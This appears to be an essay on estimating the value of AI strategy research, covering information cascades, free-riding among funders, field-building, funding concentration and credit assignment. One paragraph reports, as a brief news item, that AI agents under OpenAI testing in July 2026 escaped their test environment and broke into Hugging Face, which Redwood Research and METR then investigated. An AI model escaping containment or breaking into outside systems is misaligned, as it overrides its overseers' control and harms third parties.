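*Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2026) finds that a public report can do harm even when matching other people has real value. Suppose Bob and Carol each put 95% of their weight on matching the other, Ann puts 30% on matching Bob, and nobody tries to match Ann. If the report contributes 10% of the precision available to each person, Bob and Carol still give it a weight of 69%. Its errors pull Bob so far from the truth that Ann, who has to trade off matching the truth against matching Bob, would be better off if nobody had published it.

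In Murayama's model, nobody loses from shared information if everyone cares equally about matching others. The group as a whole loses only if the people who overreact also have many followers. A field in which two or three large foundations watch each other closely, while many small ones follow them, would roughly meet this condition. Nobody seems to have measured how closely AI funders follow one another, so the size of the effect among them is unknown.

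### Ten funders and one mistake

A shared report can make outcomes worse even if its readers don't care whether their choices match. Suppose ten funders must each judge whether an approach to AI policy works, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, about 6 in a million. Then someone publishes a study that is right 75% of the time. A funder whose judgement conflicts with the study should follow the study, because it is right more often. If all ten do so, the chance that all are wrong rises to 25%.

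Whether this matters depends on how the funders' mistakes combine. The average number of funders who are wrong falls from 3 to 2.5, so the study helps if each mistake does the same damage regardless of the others. If one funder backing the right approach would be enough, the study makes the outcome much worse. If the majority decides and a coin settles ties, the chance of a wrong decision rises from about 10% to 25%. Morris and Shin point out that errors in private judgements tend to cancel out in a large group, but an error in the public estimate remains.

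The funders could avoid most of this loss without suppressing the study. If they write down their judgements before reading it, then combine all ten with the study's result, weighting each by its reliability, they will be wrong only 7% of the time. This assumes that the ten judgements are independent.

Influential reports also make it harder to find independent opinions later. Morris and Shin (2005) describe a central bank that shapes the market's beliefs, then looks to markets for guidance and mostly gets its own views back. Similarly, a research group that surveys experts a year after publishing a famous forecast may count their agreement as confirmation, even if the forecast caused it.

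### Communication that ends exploration early

Sharing results can also stop people from testing a good idea. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that is, unknown to them, slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If the new method does badly by chance in early trials and everyone sees the results, they may all drop it, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the simulations, groups with fewer connections take longer to agree but more often settle on the better method.

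In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman gave the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found it only when learning is hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. Frey and Šešelja changed several of the model's assumptions in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020) and found that the effect of communication varied greatly with the circumstances.

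AI strategy has few researchers and noisy evidence, so it is closer than most sciences to the cases where sharing results makes outcomes worse. Hiding results would still be a poor remedy, because it would also slow the discovery of mistakes. A foundation can preserve some variety in research with less harm by continuing to fund one or two competent groups whose approach has gone out of favour.

### What to check before publishing

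Withholding a report can also do harm. Rivals may think they are further behind than they are, as the United States did in the missile race, and companies that would slow down together may never learn that they agree. A researcher therefore needs a specific reason to delay or restrict a report, and can look for one by asking a few questions about its readers.

1. Are the readers negotiating an agreement whose winners and losers the report would identify? If so, the researcher could publish after they have signed, or propose how the winners might compensate the losers.
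2. Does the report show how close rivals are, and do they believe that a small lead will decide the race? The researcher could then publish the evidence about the danger and give the comparison only to a regulator or an independent evaluator.
3. Do the readers have good information of their own that they would stop using? Asking for their judgements before they see the report preserves that information, and stating the report's error rate helps them to weigh it.
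4. Would many decisions now rest on this one study? If so, the researcher could encourage a second study that uses different data and methods.
5. Would an unfavourable result end all work on the idea? The report can say how likely such a result would be if the idea were sound, and what evidence would justify another test.

The researcher should also ask whether withholding the report would keep the information from anyone. If a rival group is likely to publish the same comparison within a month, waiting achieves little, and the researcher may do more good by publishing first and explaining the uncertainty well.

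## Strategy research as a public good

Once researchers publish a report, they can't easily charge the people who benefit from it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. A free report on slowing AI development fits the definition well, because a ministry that reads it doesn't stop a company from using the same findings.

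The social value of a study is the sum of what it is worth to everyone who uses it, but a buyer often counts only its own share. Suppose ten funders would each gain 1 unit from a study that costs 3. Together they would gain 10 units, but any funder that bought the study alone would lose 2, so nobody buys it. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 0.3 and have a net gain of 0.7. But each would gain more by letting the other nine pay, which economists call free-riding.

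Four of the funders could solve the problem by agreeing that the study goes ahead only if all four pay. Each would pay 0.75 for a gain of 1, and none could drop out and still get the findings. The other six would get the findings without paying, so all ten funders would rather be among those six.

The example assumes that each funder cares only about its own grants. If all ten had the same goals, any one of them would count all 10 units as its own gain and buy the study. The risk would then be two of them buying it without telling each other. Real philanthropists are somewhere in between, so the free-rider argument applies less strongly to them than to companies.

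### Adding up the users

Health economists already value research across everyone who could use it. Fenwick and colleagues state that research information is a public good, so they count its value to all the future patients it concerns. In their analysis of the obesity drug orlistat, perfect information is worth £24 per treatment decision. A clinic with 100 eligible patients would therefore pay at most £2,400 for it, which is too little to fund a trial. The total value reaches £2.0 million only because it covers 22,000 people already eligible and 11,000 new ones a year, discounted over eight years.

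AI strategy research has far fewer users, but much more is at stake in each decision. Its findings may also go out of date sooner. If the evidence on orlistat had become useless after a year, only the first 22,000 patients would have benefited, and its value would have fallen to about £0.5 million. An estimate of an AI strategy report's value should therefore include the number of decisions the report could inform before it goes out of date.

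The multiplication also needs one agreed estimate of the benefit per user. A health service can supply one, but Funders A and B can't, and adding up the users doesn't settle whose credence to use. If each funder values the 75% study by its own credence, the sum is 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 units, but by A's credence alone it is 49.5.

### Waiting for someone else to try it

Actors can also free-ride on one another's experiments. If one country requires AI developers to have a licence, other governments can see how well the scheme works before they risk anything themselves. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses a game in which each player repeatedly chooses between two options and can learn from everyone else's results. Each player tends to experiment too little, because it can rely on the others' trials instead.

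Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solved a simpler version of the game. A safe option pays a known amount s. A risky option pays g on average if it is good, with successes coming at random times, and nothing if it is bad. The first success proves that it is good, and until then everyone's credence in it falls. If N players cooperate, they should give up on the risky option when their credence reaches

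μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

where μ is the rate at which players discount the future, divided by the rate at which one player using a good option has successes. It is high when players are impatient or results are slow.

Suppose the safe option yields 1, the risky one yields 3 if it is good, μ is 1, and everyone starts with a credence of 0.5.

| Who is choosing | Credence at which they give up | Chance of abandoning a good option |
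|---|---|---|
| Someone who ignores the value of learning | 33% | 50% |
| One player alone | 20% | 25% |
| Ten players, each for itself | 20% | 25% |
| Ten players cooperating | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Ten self-interested players give up at the same point as one player alone, so the group abandons a good option more than five times as often as it should. This happens because somebody has to run the last trial, and that player has no reason to continue longer than it would alone. Keller and colleagues find that groups learn faster when they share the burden more equally. Players who take turns running smaller and smaller trials can eventually learn almost as much as a cooperating group, but too slowly.

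One player's trial can also encourage others. Suppose a small foundation pays for the first study of a neglected question. If the results are promising, larger funders may pay for further studies, and the foundation will learn from those too. This prospect gives it a reason to start earlier and spend more. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect.

The effect doesn't appear in the table because the first success there settles the question, so the pioneer has nothing left to learn from anyone who follows. In Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), the risky option instead produces successes at either a high or a low rate, so one success is only suggestive, and every equilibrium the paper considers has an encouragement effect. Li's *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (2021) models innovators who build on each other's public knowledge, and finds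 that the prospect of better innovations later can greatly reduce free-riding.

One study seldom settles a question in AI strategy, so this effect should be possible there. But it requires a pioneer to believe that others will follow up. A large foundation could encourage that belief, at no immediate cost, by announcing which early results would lead it to fund more work. These models also assume that all players start with the same credence, but Funder B might start out more skeptical and need far more than one promising result before paying for the next study.

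### The value of building a field

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that findings, the public good discussed so far, are the smaller part of what this research produces. He contrasts a "product model", which values research for its written answers to specific questions, with a "field-building model", which also counts how the work helps the people involved become more competent, meet others in the field, gain standing with decision-makers and train junior colleagues. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these other benefits. For technical AI safety, he thinks the written product matters more but still accounts for less than half of the value.

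Dafoe's main reason is that nobody can foresee the details of a future crisis. His example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, which depended on Soviet–American bargaining, espionage, technical facts about the bomb and the personalities of a few officials. A plan written years earlier could not have covered all this. Knowledgeable people trusted by those in power could adapt, and Dafoe thinks the most serious plan of the time would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer.

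The same history also offers a point in favour of written products. Dafoe notes that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and that this helped the physicist Leo Szilard to anticipate the danger. This is a clear case of spillover value from writing alone. Wells had no way to train Szilard or introduce him to a president, but Szilard, a reader he could not have had in mind, used his work decades later.

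A recent case supports Dafoe better. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with two METR researchers. Redwood's grant was for technical research, and nobody could have listed this investigation among its expected results. But Redwood had the skills when they were needed, and OpenAI was willing to give the outside researchers access.

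Dafoe adds that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution. By that reasoning, 80% is probably too high in 2026 for questions that legislators are already drafting rules on. It may still be about right for questions such as how to verify an international agreement that nobody has begun to negotiate.

Trained people are also not quite a public good. Any number of governments can use one report, but an expert who joins an AI company no longer has time to advise a ministry. An organisation that trains researchers can lose them to whoever pays more, so it has a reason to train too few. Standing is also partly relative. If an official can see only three experts, one researcher may gain access only when another loses it.

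### Estimating field-building without wishful counting

The gain from training people can be written as

people trained × increase in each one's chance of working in the field × years worked × extra value per year

where the extra value is measured against what the person would otherwise have done. The second factor is the one that evaluators most often get wrong. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a report by MATS, a training programme, that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Applicants to such a programme already want to work in the field, so many would have got there without it. If 65 in every 100 would have, the programme added 15 people rather than 80, and the raw figure overstates its effect more than fivefold. The 65 is invented, but a programme could estimate the real number by following applicants who narrowly missed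 a place.

Connections and standing are harder to value, because they matter only if a decision comes up and someone consults the person who has them. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a decision that a certain expert could improve by 20 units, and a 5% chance that anyone would consult her on it. Her standing is then worth 0.1 units a year. If both chances were three times as high, it would be worth 0.9, and nobody could easily show which figure was right. A research group could reduce this uncertainty a little by asking officials whom they consulted before a decision and what they would have done if that person had been unavailable, and by recording the answers.

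This uncertainty makes it easy to overstate a report's value, since researchers can always claim that a report that changed no decision built the field. Anyone who took Dafoe's 80% literally could multiply the value of any report by five, even a bad one. Dafoe observes that researchers have an incentive to tell funders a compelling story about their products. They would have the same incentive with field-building if funders started paying for it.

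A fair estimate has to include failures as well as cases like Redwood's. The sponsor could write down beforehand which people the project should equip, for what kind of decision and by when, then check on all of those people later. The estimate should also subtract something for researchers who would have done more good elsewhere.

### How concentrated is the funding?

The gap between a study's value to its buyer and its value to everyone depends on the number of buyers. In AI safety philanthropy, one buyer is much larger than the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list by a grant-making platform, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409 million, or 72% of the roughly $566 million given by all funders with a figure for that year. The list's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. The main newcomer is the OpenAI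 Foundation, with an expected $250 million, though by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants.

These shares are approximate. Manifund calls many of the numbers best guesses, some money appears in more than one row, and Coefficient Giving leaves some large grants out of its public database. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. The figures also cover AI safety as a whole, and nobody seems to publish a separate total for strategy research, although Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance lists "strategic analysis" as work it will consider.

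The shares understate the concentration of funding in one respect. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz also supplied 46% of the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the list counts separately. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, says the organisation also advises dozens of other AI safety funders.

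Suppose each funder's benefit from a study is proportional to its budget. A funder with 54% of the money would get 5.4 of the 10 units of benefit in the earlier example, so it would buy the study for 3. It would turn down only studies that cost more than 54% of their total benefit, whereas each of ten equal funders would turn down any that cost more than 10%. A model with a single decision-maker is therefore a fairly good approximation for AI safety philanthropy, and a better one if the dominant funder also cares about how well the others spend their money.

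The approximation fails on questions the dominant funder won't pay to study. Coefficient Giving says that its main donor turns down some outstanding opportunities, that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit that donor, and that other funders can correct its blind spots. The next largest funder in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million, or 11% of the total. The ten-funder problem returns almost unchanged on questions that only the smaller funders will support.

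Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that this dependence also affects what grantees do. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He runs a small fund and an advisory firm for donors, and says readers should discount his view accordingly. His point is still strong for strategy research, where a grantee may need to conclude that its own funder's plan is wrong. Lewars concedes that several large funders would have to work to avoid double-funding, and that a harmful project would have more chances to find a backer.

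No company or government is a dominant buyer of this kind. A company that paid for a public study of which safety rules work would help its rivals as much as itself. A government that paid for one would help every other country facing the same choice, and its taxpayers might object. Coefficient Giving similarly observes that the public needs data on AI progress but companies have little commercial incentive to produce it. The social value of a study could easily be ten times what any one company or government would pay, although nobody has measured this.

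### When the sum over users is too high

Of the ten funders, only those who use the study gain from it. If three act on it, their gains just cover its cost, and if only two do, their gains are less than its cost. Multiplying the gain per funder by the number who could benefit therefore overestimates the value of a report that few people use. The chance that an unrequested report changes a decision, estimated earlier at 1% to 10%, applies to each potential user in the sum.

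Some strategy research never becomes a public good, because its authors share it only in private memos. This limits the number of users, but it also weakens free-riding, since people who want the findings must pay or contribute something in return. Secrecy can be the right choice for findings whose wide disclosure would do harm. It also means that other groups may repeat the work without knowing it exists. In the ten-funder example, three identical studies would cost 9 for the same benefit of 10, and a fourth would turn the total into a loss. (Studies with independent errors are different, because they add evidence.)

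The theory of public goods predicts that too little research will be done because it assumes that sponsors consider only their own gains. Sponsors who want to persuade people may value a study for far more than that. If the 75% study cost the equivalent of 20 units, Funder A would still buy it for its effect on B, and B would think the money was wasted. This probably leads to too few studies that help many people a little, and too many on whatever a few confident sponsors most want others to believe.

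### Ways to pay for shared findings

A pooled fund lets several users split the cost. Its organisers have to stop contributors from waiting for one another. A conditional pledge can do this, as in the example of the four funders. When Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant-making round, started in 2026, its provisional list of funders included Jaan Tallinn, who would give $10 million if others contributed another $10 million. Manifund reports that the first round is now likely to grant about $45 million.

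The AI companies have their own pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with just over $10 million. Coefficient Giving committed about that much on an average day in August 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 projects, but according to Manifund, the fund appears to be winding down. Free-riding may explain why the fund is so small, though companies also have little reason to pay outsiders to find fault with them.

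With a prize, the sponsor pays only for success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised safety inspections between rival AI companies. The Corrigibility Research Fund has awarded $75,000 in retroactive prizes for work on AI systems that accept correction. Neither prize is for strategy research, where judges would struggle to define success. If they rewarded influence, persuasive reports would win whether or not they were right. A retroactive prize for forecasts or analyses that events later confirmed would be safer, but researchers would have to cover their own costs for years.

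A single funder can also commission research for everyone to use. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The UK government and the *International AI Safety Report* have both cited Epoch's work, so it has users beyond its sponsor. This is the simplest remedy where one rich funder exists, but it leaves out whatever that funder overlooks. If much of the new money comes from AI wealth, a fall in the value of the AI companies would also cut the budget for scrutinising them, as TNW points out.

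Governments can pay for assessments out of taxes, which removes free-riding within a country but not between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* addresses free-riding between countries by involving many governments in one assessment. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. A government is also unlikely to fund a study of whether its own AI strategy is a mistake, so independent funders are the best hope for that kind of research.

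## Adding the parts into one estimate without counting anything twice

A sponsor that adds up persuasion value, coordination value and the gains of other users can easily count the same grant two or three times. It can avoid most of this double counting by taking the actors in a fixed order and counting only what each one adds to the total so far.

### The procedure

1. List the actors whose choices the study could change, including those who might react badly, and write down what each would do without it.
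2. For each actor, say which result would change its choice, and to what.
3. Calculate own-decision value as if only the sponsor saw the result.
4. Add the other actors one at a time, counting only what each adds to the total so far. If two funders could each supply the same missing money, the second adds nothing.
5. Check whether any choice pays off only in combination with another. If so, value the combination as a whole.
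6. Allow for the chance that the actors ignore the result, and subtract what would have happened without the study.
7. Compare what is left with the study's cost, and with cheaper ways to persuade the same people.

The whole estimate should use one person's credence. Mixing person A's figure for one part with person B's figure for another gives a total that neither of them believes.

### An intervention that needs all $10M

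Suppose again that the intervention has an effect only if A and B commit all $10M between them, and that they get their money back otherwise. With full funding, it gains 100 units if it helps and loses 100 if it harms.

Without a study, A would commit its $1M but B would commit nothing, so A would get its money back and nothing would happen. If only A saw the study, B would still commit nothing, so the own-decision value is 0. This holds even for a perfect study, which was worth 2 units to A in the original example.

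If B also reads the 75% study, B commits its $9M after a favourable result and the intervention goes ahead. This is worth 55 units by A's credence (0.8 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 100) and 5 units by B's (0.3 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.25 × 100).

In the original example, the study was worth 49.5 units by A's credence, all of it from B's $9M. The extra 5.5 comes from A's own $1M, which now does something only if B joins in. A can book the 5.5 as persuasion value, because B's change of mind brings A's money into use, or as coordination value, because the two grants pay off only together. But it can't claim 55 units of persuasion value and then add 5.5 for coordination. (If B hadn't expected A to pay, the four steps used earlier would put the whole 55 under coordination. The total would be the same.)

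The study's value comes to 5.5 units per $1M committed, but this average would be misleading because the first $9M achieves nothing without the last million. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises charity evaluations for assuming that benefits rise smoothly with the size of a programme. When benefits don't rise smoothly, the sponsor has to ask whether its contribution will bring the total up to the minimum.

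The 55 units also depend on B being certain to act on a favourable result. If the chance is 30%, as in the example from Rethink Priorities, the value falls to 16.5 units by A's credence and 1.5 by B's. If there is also a 50% chance that another group would have published an equivalent study at about the same time, these values halve to 8.25 and 0.75, because A's study changes nothing if the other group publishes too.

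| Units of value | By A's credence (0.8) | By B's credence (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Own-decision value | 0 | 0 |
| B's $9M | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| A's $1M coming into use | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Total if B is certain to act | 55 | 5 |
| With a 30% chance that B acts | 16.5 | 1.5 |
| With a 50% chance of an equivalent study anyway | 8.25 | 0.75 |
| Cost of the study | 2 | 2 |
| Net value | 6.25 | −1.25 |

If the study costs 2 units, it is worth buying given A's credence but not given B's. A has to pay for it from another budget, because taking the cost out of its $1M would leave the intervention underfunded.

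The 50% discount and the counterfactual years in the funder model both correct for rival studies, so an estimate that applies both to the same study subtracts its effect twice.

"Equivalent" means that the other study would have reached the same result, for instance because it used the same data. If the other study's errors were independent, B would see two studies in half of all cases and would commit only if both were favourable. Taking this into account, A's study is worth about 6.6 units by A's credence and 1.9 by B's. The verdicts stay the same, but B's is now very close.

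By A's credence, getting B to commit today without a study would be worth 60 units, or about 52 after subtracting the 8.25 that the other group's study might bring anyway. If a few meetings cost almost nothing, they would be a better choice than the study as long as they had more than a 12% chance of getting B to commit. By B's credence, the same commitment would lose 40 units.

The cost of the study should include what other people spend because of it, such as the time B's staff take to check it. The payoffs already compare spending B's $9M with keeping it, so adding the $9M as a cost would count it twice.

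### Which input decides the verdict

To see which guesses matter, A can change one input at a time until the study only just covers its cost.

| Input | Value used | Break-even by A's credence | Break-even by B's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B acts on a favourable result | 30% | 7% | 80% |
| Chance of an equivalent study anyway | 50% | 88% | None: not worth buying even at 0% |
| Accuracy of the study | 75% | 70% | 83% |
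| Cost in units | 2 | 8.25 | 0.75 |

Whether the study is worth buying depends mainly on the credence that the intervention helps. With the other inputs fixed, the study is worth buying for anyone whose credence is above 0.38. A's credence is far above that and B's is below it, and no plausible change to the chance of a rival study would make them agree. A foundation deciding whether to pay for the study should therefore spend most of its effort working out its own credence that the intervention helps.

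The chance that B acts becomes just as important if B never asked for the study. The earlier estimate for unrequested reports was 1% to 10%, which includes A's break-even point of 7%. By A's credence, the study is worth 2.75 units at 10%, slightly more than its cost, and about 0.3 units at 1%.

Accuracy still has a cut-off at 70%. By A's credence, a 70% accurate study would be worth 7.5 units and a 69% accurate study would be worth nothing. B's starting credence has a similar cut-off at 0.25, below which the 75% accurate study couldn't persuade B. A small error in either input can therefore reduce the value to zero, whereas the value changes only gradually with the other inputs.

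### When several organisations claim the same gain

Suppose an independent group writes the 75% study and an advocacy group briefs B about it. B wouldn't have found the study alone, and the advocacy group would have had nothing to brief B about without it. If B is certain to act after the briefing, the gain is 55 units by A's credence. The gain would have been 0 if either group had been missing, so each can truthfully say it made a difference of 55 units. Funders A and B, whose money was also necessary, could say the same. Together the four would claim 220 units.

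None of them has miscalculated. A contributor's counterfactual credit is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without that contributor. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the mistake is adding the claims, because each one assumes that the other contributors are present. To find what the four achieved together, we have to remove all four at once, which gives 55. The post also warns against assuming that the others would have acted the same way without that contributor. If the advocacy group hadn't existed, the research group might have briefed B itself.

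Claims of credit can add up to more than the total value produced even when no contributor is strictly necessary. In an example from *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1M on bednets, which draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation that would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual credit is $1.2M and the Gates Foundation's is $400,000. These add up to $1.6M, but the two organisations bought only $1.4M of nets.

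The Shapley value is a way of dividing credit so that it always adds up to the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by imagining that the contributors arrive in a random order. Each one's value is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

where v(S) is what a set of contributors S can achieve and Pᵢ is the set of those who arrive before i. Taking the funders' money as given, the research group and the advocacy group can arrive in two orders. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 55 units, so each gets 27.5. If we count the two funders as well, all four get 13.75, although B put in nine times as much money as A.

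| Two necessary groups | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 55 | 27.5 |
| Advocacy group | 55 | 27.5 |
| Sum | 110 | 55 |

The choice between the two measures can change what the groups do. Suppose each group's work costs 30 units. If each counts the full gain of 55 as its own, both go ahead, and together they spend 60 units to gain 55. With Shapley values, each would count only 27.5 and decline. Sempere uses similar cases to argue that organisations should try to maximise their Shapley value per dollar instead of their counterfactual impact.

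But suppose the research group has already finished and spent its 30 units. The briefing would cost another 30 and gain 55, so the advocacy group should go ahead. If it decided by its Shapley value, it would not, because that value is still 27.5, less than the briefing's cost.

Shapley values also give credit to work that made no difference. In one of Shapley's examples, one trader has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. The trader with the left glove gets two-thirds of the value and the others get one-sixth each. If two groups publish equivalent studies and one advocacy group briefs B, the same split gives the advocacy group 36.7 of the 55 units and each research group 9.2. This may be a fair way to share a prize, but a sponsor who knew the other study was coming and still paid 9 units for its own would have gained no extra value.

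When deciding what to fund, it is better to compare the total gain with the total cost of all the choices that are still open. Before either group has started, the gain is 55 and the cost is 60, so the work is not worth funding. Once the study exists, the remaining cost is only 30, so the rest of the work is worth funding. This is still a counterfactual estimate, but of a joint decision. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for example for dividing a retroactive prize among several groups.

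Even then, the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in a government programme. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although the same people have been vaccinated.

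An evaluator can often avoid dividing up credit. One adviser to donors asked advocacy groups how much credit they deserved for a policy, but couldn't tell what answers such as 40% meant. It was more useful to ask when the policy would have passed without the groups.

### Errors that make estimates too high

Many inflated estimates assume that persuasion always moves people in the right direction. In the all-or-nothing example, someone who made this mistake would count 100 units whenever the result was favourable. The study would then seem worth 65 units instead of 55 by A's credence, and 40 instead of 5 by B's. After the two discounts, B's figure would be 6 units, and the study would look worth buying. A reader can test for this error by entering a sceptic's credence. If the estimate hardly changes, it probably leaves out the harm of a wrong recommendation.

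Another error is to treat the money moved as the benefit. Rethink Priorities notes that estimates of this kind of research often stop at the amount of money it influences. If B is certain to act, A expects the study to bring an average of $6.5M into the intervention and B expects $4M. These amounts are fairly close, but the study is worth 55 units by A's credence and 5 by B's. GiveWell (2011) warned donors not to take "leverage factors" (claims that each dollar given draws in several more) at face value, partly because the extra money may come from better uses. If B's $9M would otherwise have gained 1 unit per $1M, the study's value would fall to 49 units by A's credence and 1.4 by B's. The error is easy to spot because the result is in dollars and the estimate omits what those dollars would have done otherwise.

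An organisation can also count the same funder in several projects. Suppose it plans three reports for funder B and gives each a 30% chance of moving B's $9M. Crediting each report with $2.7M gives a total of $8.1M, which is too high because B can commit the money only once. If the three chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one report succeeds, and the expected amount is $5.9M. If the reports all succeed or fail together, because B either listens to the organisation or doesn't, the expected amount is $2.7M.

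An evaluator can find this error by adding up the claims on each funder's money across all projects. A fourth report would take the claims to $10.8M, more than B has. The World Health Organization had the same problem with causes of death in the 1990s, when separate teams produced the figures for each disease. In one poor country, the deaths attributed to malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles exceeded the total number of deaths.

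Founders Pledge avoids double counting in one of its models by treating a group of funders as a single agent with a shared budget. This works if the funders agree on how cost-effective their options are. Treating A and B this way would hide their disagreement, which the verdict depends on.

Finally, an estimate may leave out harmful reactions. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that publishing the study provokes a reaction, such as a rival country speeding up its AI programme, that does 100 units of harm. Half the time, an equivalent study from the other group would have provoked the same reaction anyway, so the expected loss from A's study is 0.5 × 0.125 × 100 = 6.25 units, exactly enough to cancel A's net gain. The 30% discount doesn't apply to this loss, because the rival can react to the report even if B ignores it.

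An estimate with this flaw often multiplies a positive benefit by a string of probabilities, so the result can't fall below zero. Adding a line for each actor who might respond badly, with the probability and size of the resulting loss, at least makes a negative result possible. The sponsor may be unable to estimate these numbers well, but it can still work out how large the loss would have to be to change the decision.
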